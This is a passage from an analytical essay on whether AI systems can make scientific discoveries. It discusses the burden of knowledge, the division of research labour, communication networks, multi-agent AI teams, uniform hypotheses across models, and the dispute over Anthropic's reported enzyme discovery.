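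Trying to pick the best designs in advance had no clear benefit. In the first three rounds, another language model, playing the part of a senior scientist, graded the designs. The best recipes came from high-graded and low-graded designs alike, and costs kept falling in the next two rounds, which had no grading. This was not a controlled comparison, but a few hundred bad recipes do little harm in a round of thousands, so there is less to gain from removing them.

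The cheap test was also an imperfect guide to the result people wanted. Recipes generally produce more protein in larger tubes than in the small wells of a plate, probably because the reactions get more oxygen. Of the six best recipes in tubes, the cheapest per gram had the lowest yield of the six in the wells. The researchers found it because they picked a varied set of promising recipes and retested them in tubes by hand. When they used another of the six to make twelve other proteins, they could detect only nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) warns that the gains may not carry over to other proteins or systems.

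### What cheap reasoning leaves scarce

DeBardeleben considers what would happen if AI became better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that someone can do on a computer. He thinks hypotheses and analyses would become plentiful, and that four other things would limit science:

- selection, which means deciding which questions and proposals deserve attention
- physical access to materials and instruments
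- validation, which means working out what the evidence supports
- institutional choice, in which someone with the authority to do so decides what to fund or which risks to accept, and answers for the outcome

His example is a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to narrow them to forty. The programme picks six to make, but there is only enough instrument time to measure two. Someone then has to check the measurements against calibration records and each sample's history. If one candidate would teach the researchers more and another would better serve an urgent project, a manager also has to choose between them.

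DeBardeleben answers the objection that capable agents should make selection and validation easier too, since both are largely reasoning. He accepts that agents can improve both, but argues that some tasks depend on things reasoning can't supply. No model has access to a measurement nobody has made, and authority and public legitimacy have to come from an institution.

He is right about measurements, and the 2004 robot had already faced this limit on a small scale. For five of the eight genes, it couldn't narrow the answer to a single enzyme because the team didn't have the nutrients for the experiments needed, so a better rule for selecting experiments would not have helped.

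His answer is less convincing about selection. If an instrument had time for all forty materials, choosing between them would hardly matter. Selection is hard in his example mainly because instrument time is scarce, and better reasoning should make it easier. But it is still hard now. DeBardeleben cites a test of methods for ranking hypotheses in which even the better method was far from reliable, although the hypotheses had already been published.

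Institutions can impose a different kind of limit. A society may require an accountable person to approve dangerous experiments, and this can prevent a discovery. Such a rule governs who may act and doesn't show that discovery requires any particular ability. DeBardeleben works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which would benefit if facilities and official authority became more valuable, but this doesn't affect his point about measurements.

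### When cheap tests are not enough

A discoverer can replace careful choice with mass testing if the tests are cheap, can run at the same time and measure the right thing, and if the candidates include a good answer. Eve's search through 1,600 drugs met these conditions, as do many searches whose results a computer can check. Under these conditions, looking for the single most decisive experiment is mostly a way to cope with having too few people to run the tests.

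Slow growth removes only some of this advantage. Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, but a typical one took four days, so if each round depended on the results of the last, it could complete at most about 90 rounds a year. More robots would have allowed more experiments per round, but the yeast would have grown no faster. Similarly, a study that follows mice for two years allows only five successive rounds in a decade, however many mice there are. When rounds are scarcer than tests, it makes sense to run many tests at once, as the scientist with 165 tests did, even if most turn out to be unnecessary.

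Rare events limit both the number of tests scientists can run and the number of rounds they can run them in. To measure how the Sun's gravity bent starlight in 1919, astronomers had to wait for a total eclipse that lasted only a few minutes. They had to decide beforehand which stars to photograph and with what equipment, because they couldn't repeat the observation the next day. A machine would have had to make the same decisions, and although it could have compared far more plans, it could have carried out only those for which it had telescopes in the right place.

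When scientists have only one large instrument, they must choose every day how to use it. An hour of telescope time used on one star can't be used on another, and a particle accelerator can't run every proposed experiment at once. Building a second instrument may take years, so in the meantime any scientist using the first, human or machine, has to estimate which measurement will reveal the most for the time it takes.

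## The burden of knowledge and specialization

Estimating which measurement will reveal the most takes thorough knowledge of the field, which people need many years to acquire. Their successors start from nothing and have more to learn. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) calls this the burden of knowledge in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*. Isaac Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones adds that one must first climb up their backs, which gets harder as knowledge grows.

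Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither of them really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and according to a history that Jones quotes, he was probably the only person in the world who did. If people specialize only because nobody can learn everything, an artificial scientist that can learn far more may not need to specialize.

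### How long to study, and how narrowly

In Jones's model, people decide at the start of their careers whether to become innovators and, if so, what to learn. A field contains an amount of knowledge *D*, which he calls its depth, and an innovator learns a fraction *b* of it. The cost of learning is

(*b* × *D*)^*ε*,

where *ε* determines how quickly the cost rises with the amount learned. Innovators with broader knowledge have more ideas, because they have more to combine, and the model makes their rate of ideas proportional to *b*^*β*. (*β* has to be smaller than *ε*, or there would be no best point at which to stop learning.) Carrying out an idea takes knowledge of the whole field, so a team needs about 1/*b* people.

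Suppose *ε* is 1, *β* is ½, the field contains 4 units of knowledge, and an innovator's ideas are worth 4√*b* over a career.

| Fraction of the field learned | Value of ideas | Cost of learning | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Learning a quarter of the field is best, so a team needs four people. Now suppose the field grows to 16 units and ideas become worth 2.8 times as much because the economy has grown too. Learning an eighth of the field is then best. Each innovator learns 2 units instead of 1 but covers half as large a share of the field, so a team needs eight people.

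Expertise narrows only when knowledge grows faster than the amount people find worthwhile to learn. If the field had grown to just 8 units and ideas had doubled in value, each innovator would have learned twice as much and still covered a quarter of the field.

In the model, people avoid fields that pay badly for the effort, and crowding reduces the income from fields that pay well, until all fields pay the same. Innovators also spend the same amount on learning in every field, so those in fields with more to learn specialize more narrowly and work in larger teams.

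### Evidence from patents and Nobel Prizes

Jones compared the model with 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. Patents don't give inventors' ages, so he wrote a program that looked up names and postcodes on a website of birthdays and found about 56,000 matches. He also included figures on Nobel laureates from his earlier work.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | 1975–1999 | From 1.73 to 2.33 |
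| Age at first patent | 1985–1999 | Up 0.66 years per decade |
| Chance that a lone inventor's next patent is in a different field | 1975–1993 | Down about 6% per decade, from an average of 54% |
| Age at which Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work | 1873–1998 | Up 5.8 years per century |
| Age at which Nobel laureates received their highest degree | 1858–1990 | Up 4.1 years per century |

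The trends are more informative together than separately. If there were no more to learn than before, people who studied longer should have broader knowledge, but these inventors apparently became narrower. The Nobel trend is a weak guide to individuals, though. The year of the work accounts for less than 3% of the variation in laureates' ages, so many young people still made great discoveries.

The comparison between fields also fits the model. In 31 of 36 areas of technology, inventors received their first patent at an average age of about 29. But average team size ranged from 1.41 for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. To estimate how much knowledge lay behind a patent, Jones counted the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Inventors with more knowledge behind their patents worked in larger teams and, if they worked alone, switched fields less. However, a large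 increase in this measure (one standard deviation) was associated with a rise of at most a tenth of a year in age at first patent.

This agreement would be impressive if the model had predicted the facts in advance, but it is unclear whether it did. Jones (2005), an earlier version of the paper, presents the model's six predictions and then the tests. The 2008 version presents the six facts first and then the model as an explanation of them. If Jones knew the facts when he built the model, the agreement is weaker evidence for the model.

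The ages also come from an unusual sample. Inventors gave a postcode only if they had not yet assigned the patent to an employer, so the ages come from people who had worked independently at least once. They make up only 7.5% of American inventors.

### Falling research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) reach a related conclusion from different evidence. (This Jones is Charles Jones, another economist.) They compare the number of researchers with the progress they make. The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years for decades (Moore's Law), but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues also find falling research productivity in other industries and products.

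Research productivity would fall if researchers had too much to learn, but it would also fall if people found the easiest ideas first, which economists call fishing out. The two explanations have similar effects in Jones's formula for economic growth, so growth figures alone can't separate them. The difference matters for artificial scientists because a machine that easily learns everything can escape the burden of knowledge, but would still face a shortage of easy ideas if those had already been found.

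Ideas also may not have become more expensive at all. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes research by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who studied more than four decades of data from American firms. They find that firms get, if anything, more ideas per dollar of research, and that ideas contribute about as much to a firm's growth as they used to. Growth slowed because of other trends that affect all firms. EIG suggests these may include a slower spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest and slower workforce growth.

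Fort and colleagues use patent data, whereas the other group uses chip density, which measures the improvement itself. A firm could produce more patents per dollar while each one improved its chips less. But then the link between ideas and growth would probably have weakened, and Fort and colleagues did not find that.

### Do new theories, tools or institutions explain it away?

Knowledge accumulates, but some of it also becomes obsolete. Astronomers no longer have to master Ptolemy's system, in which planets circle points that themselves circle the Earth. Jones accepts that a scientific revolution could reduce the burden by making knowledge simpler. Physics offers some support, since Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he published the first version of quantum mechanics in 1925.

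But new theories often add to what students have to learn. They still study Newton's mechanics, because it works very well for most purposes, and then study relativity and quantum mechanics. Replacing a theory also usually requires knowing it well enough to see what is wrong with it. The age of achievement rose over the period of the Nobel figures, which includes both revolutions, so new theories may have slowed the increase but evidently did not stop it.

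Tools spare people a great deal of learning too. A biologist can use an electron microscope without knowing how to build one, because its makers learned that. But the evidence suggests that changing fields has become harder for scientists, when it should have become easier if tools spared them enough learning. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin, Benjamin Jones and colleagues (2025) measured how far each new piece of work departed from its authors' previous work. The main analysis covers 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million American patents, according to Nature Asia.

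The further researchers moved, the fewer citations their new papers received and the less likely those papers were to be among the 5% most cited. In an April talk, *AI in Research & Development*, Jones (2026) showed that this penalty was larger in the 1990s than in the 1970s, and larger again in the 2010s.

People who change fields may do so because their earlier work was going badly, which could explain some of the penalty. The COVID-19 pandemic helps test this explanation because it gave many successful researchers a reason to change subject. Papers on COVID-19 had more influence than usual, but the penalty for moving far from earlier work remained.

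A harder objection to answer is that institutions changed along with the amount of knowledge. Universities might keep people in training longer because there are too few permanent jobs, and funders might prefer established researchers with safe projects. An anonymous referee, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), suggests that changing journal preferences and the timing of rewards might explain the pivot penalty. But journal preferences can't easily explain why patents show the same pattern.

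Jones's data partly support both sides. Teams grew in all 36 areas of technology and under every type of patent owner, including companies and governments, so universities can't be the whole explanation. But average team size grew by about 0.39 inventors per decade on patents owned by American companies and other non-government organizations, and by only about 0.05 on patents that still belonged to their inventors. Independent inventors presumably faced much of the same growth in knowledge, so organizations seem to account for part of the growth in teams, or at least to make it possible. The rise in age is harder to attribute to institutions, because the data on it come from people who had worked independently at some point.

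The burden of knowledge is therefore probably real, but nobody has shown how much of the slowdown in research it causes.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

If researchers know less and less of the whole, they should miss discoveries that combine facts from different fields. Don Swanson, an information scientist, found an example in 1986. In people with Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten, which cuts off circulation. Some papers reported that these patients tended to have unusually thick blood, and others, on diet, reported that fish oil made blood thinner. Together they suggested that fish oil might help, but as King explains, nobody had published the connection. A small clinical trial later found that fish oil helped some patients.

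Swanson needed no new experiment to form his hypothesis, because both halves of it were already in print. A specialist in circulation could easily have known one half and a specialist in nutrition the other. Farmer describes what may be a more recent case, in which a language model found that astronomers and physicists were using equivalent equations for two different kinds of distortion.

Reading both halves isn't enough, though. If medicine has 10,000 topics, there are about 50 million pairs of them, and many will have something in common, such as blood pressure. A program that proposed a treatment for each of these would bury the fish oil hypothesis among useless ones. The program would also have to notice the direction of each effect, since a food that thickened the blood might make Raynaud's syndrome worse. Wide reading supplies many more hypotheses, so judging them well matters more.

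Swanson's work also shows that a discoverer can combine two fields without mastering either. He was not a physician and had not read everything, but he had a good way to search the literature and knew what kind of gap to look for.

### What copying removes

Jones thinks AI might escape the limits on human breadth. In his talk, he quotes Einstein's 1932 remark that "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited". Language models, he says, learn from almost all available text and can therefore combine a much wider range of ideas than a person can. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) suggests that this breadth may be an essential advantage.

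His earlier model shows why copying makes such a difference. A thousand human chemists need a thousand educations, but a thousand copies of a trained model need only one. If *n* copies share the cost, each one's share is

(*b* × *D*)^*ε* / *n*.

In the example with 4 units of knowledge, learning the whole field becomes the best choice when only two copies share the cost. Training a language model costs far more than educating a person, but companies run so many copies that the training cost per copy can still be small. Developers repeat the training when they build a new model from scratch, but only once for all its copies.

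Lifespan, one of Griffiths's three limits, matters here because a person has to finish learning with enough working years left to use the knowledge. A copied AI model doesn't face this problem. Each extra copy will still add less value if the copies keep having the same ideas, and Jones's model includes this duplication among people with the same expertise.

It is unclear whether AI lets human researchers work outside their own fields. The economist Huiyu Li, who interviewed Jones after his talk, said AI could check her papers and code for consistency, something she couldn't do before. This helps her within her own field. Jones said he can discuss quantum mechanics with ChatGPT and seem to learn something, but as an economist he finds it very hard to tell whether the answers are right.

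The burden of knowledge partly returns because AI's work is hard to check. Suppose a project has 50 steps that all have to be right, and a model gets each step right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole project has only a 36% chance of being right. Someone who knows the field may find the mistake, but a newcomer who relied on AI to avoid years of study may not. A good test would be whether the pivot penalty is smaller for researchers who use AI. Hill and colleagues' main data end in 2015, too early to show this.

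### When other tasks hold research back

Even a machine that knew every field would speed up only the parts of research that depend on what it knows. Jones models research as a set of tasks and treats overall progress as an average of how well people and machines do them. If tasks depend on one another, the ordinary average is misleading, because a rocket with a perfect fuel tank and no engine doesn't fly half as well. He often uses the harmonic mean, which for two tasks with productivities *x* and *y* is

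2 / (1/*x* + 1/*y*).

If both start at 1 and the first becomes infinitely productive, the harmonic mean rises only to 2.

Jones then works out what infinitely productive machines would do for a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on equipment and other things besides staff. If AI does half of the work covered by that third, and does it infinitely well, progress speeds up by 44%. The other figures assume that all the existing machine tasks become infinitely productive:

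| Share of human tasks that machines take over | Maximum increase in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

The choice of the harmonic mean rests partly on a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, which found that the harmonic mean roughly described the typical scientific or technical field. But that study compared combinations of people, and machines might combine differently. The calculation also assumes that machines can't make up for a slow task by doing more of another, for example by replacing some experiments with better analysis.

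For the same reason, gradual automation can make discovery faster without making it keep accelerating. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* explains a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones with a simplified example in which machines take over 2.3% of the remaining human tasks each year. An advance that would have taken a century then takes 23 years, and so does the next one, even when machines are doing 99% of the tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if machines can do every essential task, or if the tasks they do can substitute for the rest.

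### Why machines may still specialize

A language model can learn from millions of papers, but it can't examine them all at once. If a paper is 10,000 tokens long, a model with a million-token context can hold about a hundred papers. It can also draw on its training, but it may not recall a fact that appeared only once in its training data, or connect that fact with another. A machine looking for another connection like the one involving fish oil therefore still has to choose what to read closely. But it can choose again for every question, whereas a human scientist makes much of this choice when choosing a career.

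Some knowledge is missing from the papers, so a model can't learn it by reading them. King says that people still have a better tacit understanding of experiments, meaning practical knowledge they can't easily put into words. In the protein project at Ginkgo, for example, staff had to replace solutions that were giving inconsistent results. An automated laboratory could record much of what its staff notice and do, and every copy of a model that had learned from the record would have the same knowledge. But some of that knowledge would apply only to a particular machine or batch of chemicals.

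Specialized systems have also produced some of the best results so far. Jones points out that AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and does nothing else. GNoME, another Google DeepMind system, learned from known stable materials and predicted about ten times as many new ones. Laboratories still have to find out which of the new materials people can make and use. Both systems benefit from methods built for one kind of problem, as the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest.

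This kind of specialization limits an artificial scientist less than it limits a person. A chemist who spends ten years learning about catalysts can't spend those years on proteins. An artificial scientist can use one specialized program for catalysts and another for proteins, and run each only when needed. But it needs enough knowledge of both fields to choose the right program and notice when a result is doubtful. For example, a general system that relied on one of AlphaFold's less reliable predictions could spend months designing a drug to fit the wrong protein shape.

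## Scientific communities, division of labour and criticism

A colleague who works with AlphaFold every day might spot that mistake before anyone started on the drug. Besides catching errors, a scientific community pools effort and knowledge. Hundreds of people can build an instrument that nobody could build alone, and each can know a part of the field that the others never had time to learn. A community can also pursue several approaches to a problem at once, in case the most popular one fails.

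Ten thousand identical copies of a model can do far more work than one, but they may all take the same approach and miss the same errors.

### Why some researchers should use the worse method

Suppose one method of solving a problem works with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.3, and one researcher is enough to find out whether either method works. Someone working alone should choose the first method. If nine more researchers make the same choice, the chance of a solution is still 0.6, because the method works either for all of them or for none. But if one of the ten switches to the other method, and the methods fail independently, both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the chance of a solution rises to 0.72.

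The gain from trying both methods depends on how their failures are related. Trying both adds nothing if the second method works only when the first does, but gives a 0.9 chance of a solution if the two never both work.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, tells a story about chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can take X-ray images or guess and build models. They all use X-rays because everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, but only model building could have succeeded, so they are "still working on the problem."

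In one version of his model, extra researchers improve a method's chances by less and less, so that *n* researchers succeed with probability

*p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*)).

Here *p* is the chance of success with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods never both work. With *N* researchers in total, the best number to put on the first method is then

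(*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

For ten chemists, with *k* = 0.5 and the probabilities above, this comes to about 5.7, so six chemists should use the first method and four the second. This split gives an 83% chance of success, compared with 60% if all ten use the first.

Selfish chemists may do almost as well. Suppose there is a prize for finding the structure, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all ten chemists use the first method, each has a 6% chance of winning, but one who switched to the second would have a 12% chance. Others have similar reasons to switch until seven are using the first method and three the second, when nobody can gain by moving. The community's chance of success is then 81%.

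Ambition doesn't always produce this result. If a method is nearly hopeless until several people work on it, nobody gains by switching to it alone. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory director who can move her whole staff at once may solve the problem. Stubbornness can help too. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents.

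In Kitcher's model, chemists need a good idea of each method's chances of success, which he admits is an idealization. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a description of work by Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, reports that slightly weakening two of the key assumptions in models like Kitcher's changes the behaviour those models predict. The case for dividing researchers between methods is therefore stronger than the case that researchers will divide themselves well by acting selfishly.

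Kitcher also imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who directs all research. Someone running ten thousand copies of a model has something close to this power and can tell four thousand of them to try the second method. The copies don't need ambition or stubbornness, but the person or program in charge has to recognize that the second method is worth trying.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), however, in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect AI scientists to work for different institutions with different aims. They propose an economy in which agents and people would trade scientific resources and receive credit for their contributions, partly to reduce duplicated work and keep projects varied. Competition for credit might then spread agents across methods, much as the prize does with the chemists in Kitcher's example.

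### When hearing less from colleagues helps

Kitcher's chemists know the odds from the start, whereas real researchers have to learn them from results, including one another's. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, used a model from economics to study how this can go wrong. In a medical version of the model, doctors know that an old treatment cures half of all patients, but don't know whether a new one is slightly better or slightly worse. Each round goes as follows:

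1. Each doctor gives her patients the treatment she currently thinks is better.
2. She counts how many recover and sees the results of the doctors she is in contact with.
3. She revises her opinion of the new treatment, and the next round begins.

Suppose the new treatment cures 55% of patients. There is still about a one-in-four chance that fewer than half of a doctor's first ten patients will recover. If all the doctors see a few unlucky results like this, they may all go back to the old treatment. They already know how well that one works, and using it gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake.

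If each doctor hears from only two others, unlucky results reach fewer people and some doctors keep testing the new treatment. In Zollman's simulations, communities with fewer connections were more likely to settle on the better treatment but took longer.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied the numbers in the model and found that sparse communication helps only for some of them. It helps mainly when the treatments are almost equally good, the community is small and each doctor treats few patients, so that luck has a large effect. If each doctor treated 1,000 patients instead of ten, the chance that fewer than half would recover on the 55% treatment would be below one in a thousand, so there would hardly ever be a misleading result to keep from spreading. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that telling scientists to communicate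 less is generally bad advice.

Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that extreme initial beliefs also keep a community of scientists from agreeing too soon, since it takes a lot of evidence to change their minds. But if these scientists also hear little from one another, they may never agree. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argue that slowness to change one's mind, garbled messages and sparse networks all prevent early agreement by keeping different solutions under consideration for a while.

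An experiment with human groups, described in Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, fits this idea. People who could always see each other's answers explored too little. Those who saw them only every third round explored more on their own and could still copy a good answer when someone found one.

The doctors in Zollman's model benefit from limited communication because they never deliberately test a treatment they think is worse. Real doctors have ethical reasons not to. An artificial scientist working on yeast could read every result and still reserve a tenth of its experiments for the option that looks worse, much as Eve tested some compounds because it was unsure about them. Any discoverer with noisy evidence needs to keep testing options that may have done badly by chance. Limiting communication is one way to make human researchers do this, and a machine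 can do it by following a rule.

### One agent or a team

Developers of AI systems often divide a task among several agents. When the results look impressive, it is hard to tell whether the division helped, because a team usually uses much more computing than one agent. The preregistered study *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) deals with this by limiting the team's output to a budget based on what the single agent used. Both systems do the same 50 tasks three times.

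*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team. On financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts of the task, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the ones before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

A single agent has the whole history of a task in one memory. Agents in a team have to send each other messages, which use up part of the budget and can leave out something important. One agent's mistake can also mislead the rest. Summarizing fifty reports requires few messages, but when a team is trying to find out why an experiment failed, the clue may be a detail that one agent did not think worth passing on.

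Griffiths's limit on communication also applies to machines, though less severely. Engineers can copy an agent along with everything in its context, but they can't easily merge what the two copies have learned since the copying. One copy has to read the other's notes, as a human colleague would.

These results come from particular tasks and kinds of team, and none of the tasks was to make a scientific discovery. Research usually includes both work that agents can divide and work they can't. The roughly 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem could explore many ideas at once, but the parts of the final proof had to fit together.

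### When critics share the same blind spots

Agents in a team can also check one another's work. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* describes a design in which one agent proposes models, another looks for inconsistencies, a third tests the predictions against data and a fourth coordinates them. This checking helps more when the critics make different mistakes. If each of three reviewers has a 70% chance of catching an error, and they miss it independently, the chance that at least one catches it is about 97%. If they always miss it together, the chance stays at 70%.

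Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, doubt that artificial critics add much, arguing that a critic can only choose among ideas the underlying model has already produced. They cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of records and revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26% of cases. The choice of model explained far more of the variation in success than the software around it did.

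Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that people ignore contrary evidence too, but argue that an AI system should be compared with science as a whole, where rivals try to replicate a result and have something to gain by refuting it. This is a fair standard for the quality of the final results. But any check that doesn't share a scientist's mistake can correct it, whether or not it comes from a rival. A program that checks proofs catches errors that mathematicians might miss, and an experiment can refute a hypothesis that every critic likes. Human critics are most valuable where neither kind of check is available, for example in deciding whether an experiment measured the right thing.

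### Similar ideas from different models

Bisht and colleagues tested whether models from different companies give independent opinions, using 12 models from four companies. They gave each model 50 papers on materials science and 52 on biology, and asked it for ten new hypotheses extending each paper. They then converted every hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum.

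| | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of hypotheses from one model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity of hypotheses from different companies' models | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Effective number of different hypotheses, ten from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Effective number of different hypotheses, one from each of ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

Asking ten models instead of one increased the variety by only about 20–25%. For Kitcher's problem, ten models are more like ten people using the same method than ten people using different methods.

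The measure is rough, though. All the hypotheses about a paper were bound to share its subject, and the comparison doesn't show whether human specialists would have been more varied. Hypotheses that are similar in meaning can also disagree scientifically. For example, "fish oil thickens blood" and "fish oil thins blood" use nearly the same words but have opposite consequences for a patient.

Bisht and colleagues suspect that the uniformity comes partly from preference training, in which people judge a model's answers and developers adjust it towards the ones they like. Similar training texts could produce the same pattern, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. In either case, a developer could avoid uniformity by assigning each agent a different starting assumption, or by keeping the best candidate of each kind, as some evolutionary search programs do. Human communities have some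 of this variety without anyone arranging it, because their members have had different teachers and different failures.

There is also evidence that AI narrows what human scientists study. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis by Hao and others of 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI use was associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics studied and 22% less engagement between scientists. Scientists who adopt new tools may already have been more productive, so the first two figures probably overstate AI's effect. The narrowing is small, but it illustrates the kind of conflict between individual and community that Kitcher described. Each scientist may do well by moving to a topic with plenty of data, where AI works best, while the community loses some of its less popular approaches.

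### Careers and long, risky projects

Career incentives can narrow the range of problems scientists study, even without AI. Bisht and colleagues say that scientists rarely attempt long, risky problems because their incentives favour small advances. Suppose a five-year project has a 10% chance of a major discovery and otherwise produces nothing worth publishing. A funder who supports a hundred such projects can expect ten discoveries, but a young researcher who takes on one has a 90% chance of having nothing to publish when her contract ends.

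Scientists who are right can also suffer for it, at least for a while. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Other scientists were hostile to him for several years. The pattern came from a new kind of ordered solid, now called a quasicrystal, and Shechtman received the Nobel Prize 29 years after his observation.

An AI agent has no contract to lose, so it could in principle spend five years on a project that will probably fail. Scientists' caution about such projects comes from the length and insecurity of human careers and has little to do with what discovery requires. But the people who pay for the agent may be as impatient as a university. Training that rewards completing tasks may also make an agent cautious, by teaching it to prefer tasks it can complete. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had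 no careers to protect, yet they soon gave up their most ambitious hypotheses.

Career incentives can encourage risky choices as well as safe ones. Kitcher's prize gives chemists a reason to leave a crowded method, whereas having to publish several papers a year encourages them to stay with it. A designer who rewards artificial scientists will also have to choose which of these behaviours to encourage.

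### Are present agents built for discovery?

Bisht and colleagues argue that present AI agents are not built for autonomous discovery in the natural sciences, and uniformity is one of their four reasons. The other three concern how agents get their problems, what they learn from and how they are tested. Bisht and colleagues accept that agents are useful assistants, and they make an exception for mathematics, where a program can check a proof quickly.

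People still choose the problems. A program such as MatterGen can design materials with a specified property, but someone has to decide whether conductivity or ease of manufacture matters more for a solid battery electrolyte (the part that carries charged atoms between the electrodes). Bisht and colleagues add that AI makes this judgement worse by drawing attention to whatever is easy to measure.

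Published papers also leave out most failures and much practical knowledge. A chemist may know that several laboratories have quietly given up on a family of materials, but a model trained on the literature has no record of this. In 2016 researchers trained a program on unpublished records of failed chemical reactions, and the reactions it chose succeeded more often than those experienced chemists chose. This supports the claim that failures are valuable, but also shows that a machine can learn from them once someone supplies the records.

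The last complaint is that most tests reward a single correct prediction, whereas real investigations last for months and their results change the questions. Some AI systems do respond to experimental results. Adam revised the probabilities of its hypotheses after each set of experiments, and GPT-5 used the robots' measurements to design new recipes for making protein. Bisht and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that current agents have no mechanism for using physical results to revise the models behind their predictions. But both systems had fixed goals, and neither had to decide partway through that it was measuring the wrong thing.

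Bisht and colleagues say these shortcomings are inherent in how developers train and use agents, and that larger models alone won't remove them. Their proposed remedies include records of failed experiments, training that preserves varied answers, and a lasting record of what an agent believes and how strongly. Developers could make all of these changes, and if they worked, an artificial scientist would have some of the benefits of a community without belonging to one.

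### Finding a truth and having it accepted

Some philosophers think better design alone would not remove the difficulty. Buccella (2026) argues in *Should We Expect AI to 'Do' Science?* that science gets its legitimacy from human abilities, values and ways of living. In her view, scientists create knowledge through skilled practice, debate and agreed standards, so fully automated science would be a caricature. She also says AlphaFold provides no new knowledge by itself and only makes analysing existing information more efficient.

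Her description of science fits its history well, but it combines the question of whether a claim is true with the question of whether scientists should rely on it. A protein's shape doesn't depend on who predicted it or whether anyone has debated the prediction. But other scientists should rely on the prediction only if it has passed checks that they have reason to trust, and communities set the standards for those checks. A machine working alone could therefore discover something true without being able to get it accepted.

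The claim about AlphaFold is harder to defend. Kepler also worked from existing observations, yet few people would deny that his laws were new knowledge. In its blind test, AlphaFold likewise went beyond the structures it had learned from.

The physicist Georgescu argues more narrowly in *Science Needs Scientists* that understanding needs human participation, though she accepts that machines can make discoveries. She relies on de Regt's view that a theory is intelligible to scientists when they have the skills to use it fruitfully. People can't acquire those skills from a list of results, which may be why mathematicians said they had learned so little from the Navier–Stokes proof.

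A reader of Georgescu's essay asked why another AI system couldn't be the one to use the theory fruitfully. De Regt's definition doesn't seem to rule this out. Georgescu gives a good reason for people to stay involved if they want to understand the world themselves, but a group of machines might make discoveries and build on them without people understanding the results.

Acceptance still matters in practice, because a discovery that nobody trusts won't lead to a medicine or a second experiment. It also determines who gets the credit, which can be hard to settle when a machine has learned from the community it works in.

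### Who discovered the enzymes?

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which read RNA and make matching DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched a huge collection of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, and the 20 most promising were examined more closely. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. Anthropic said its AI had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own".

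Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that a 2023 patent filing includes them. He had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished manuscript about the enzymes, and he worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to those conversations, and that it knew of no published description of the system.

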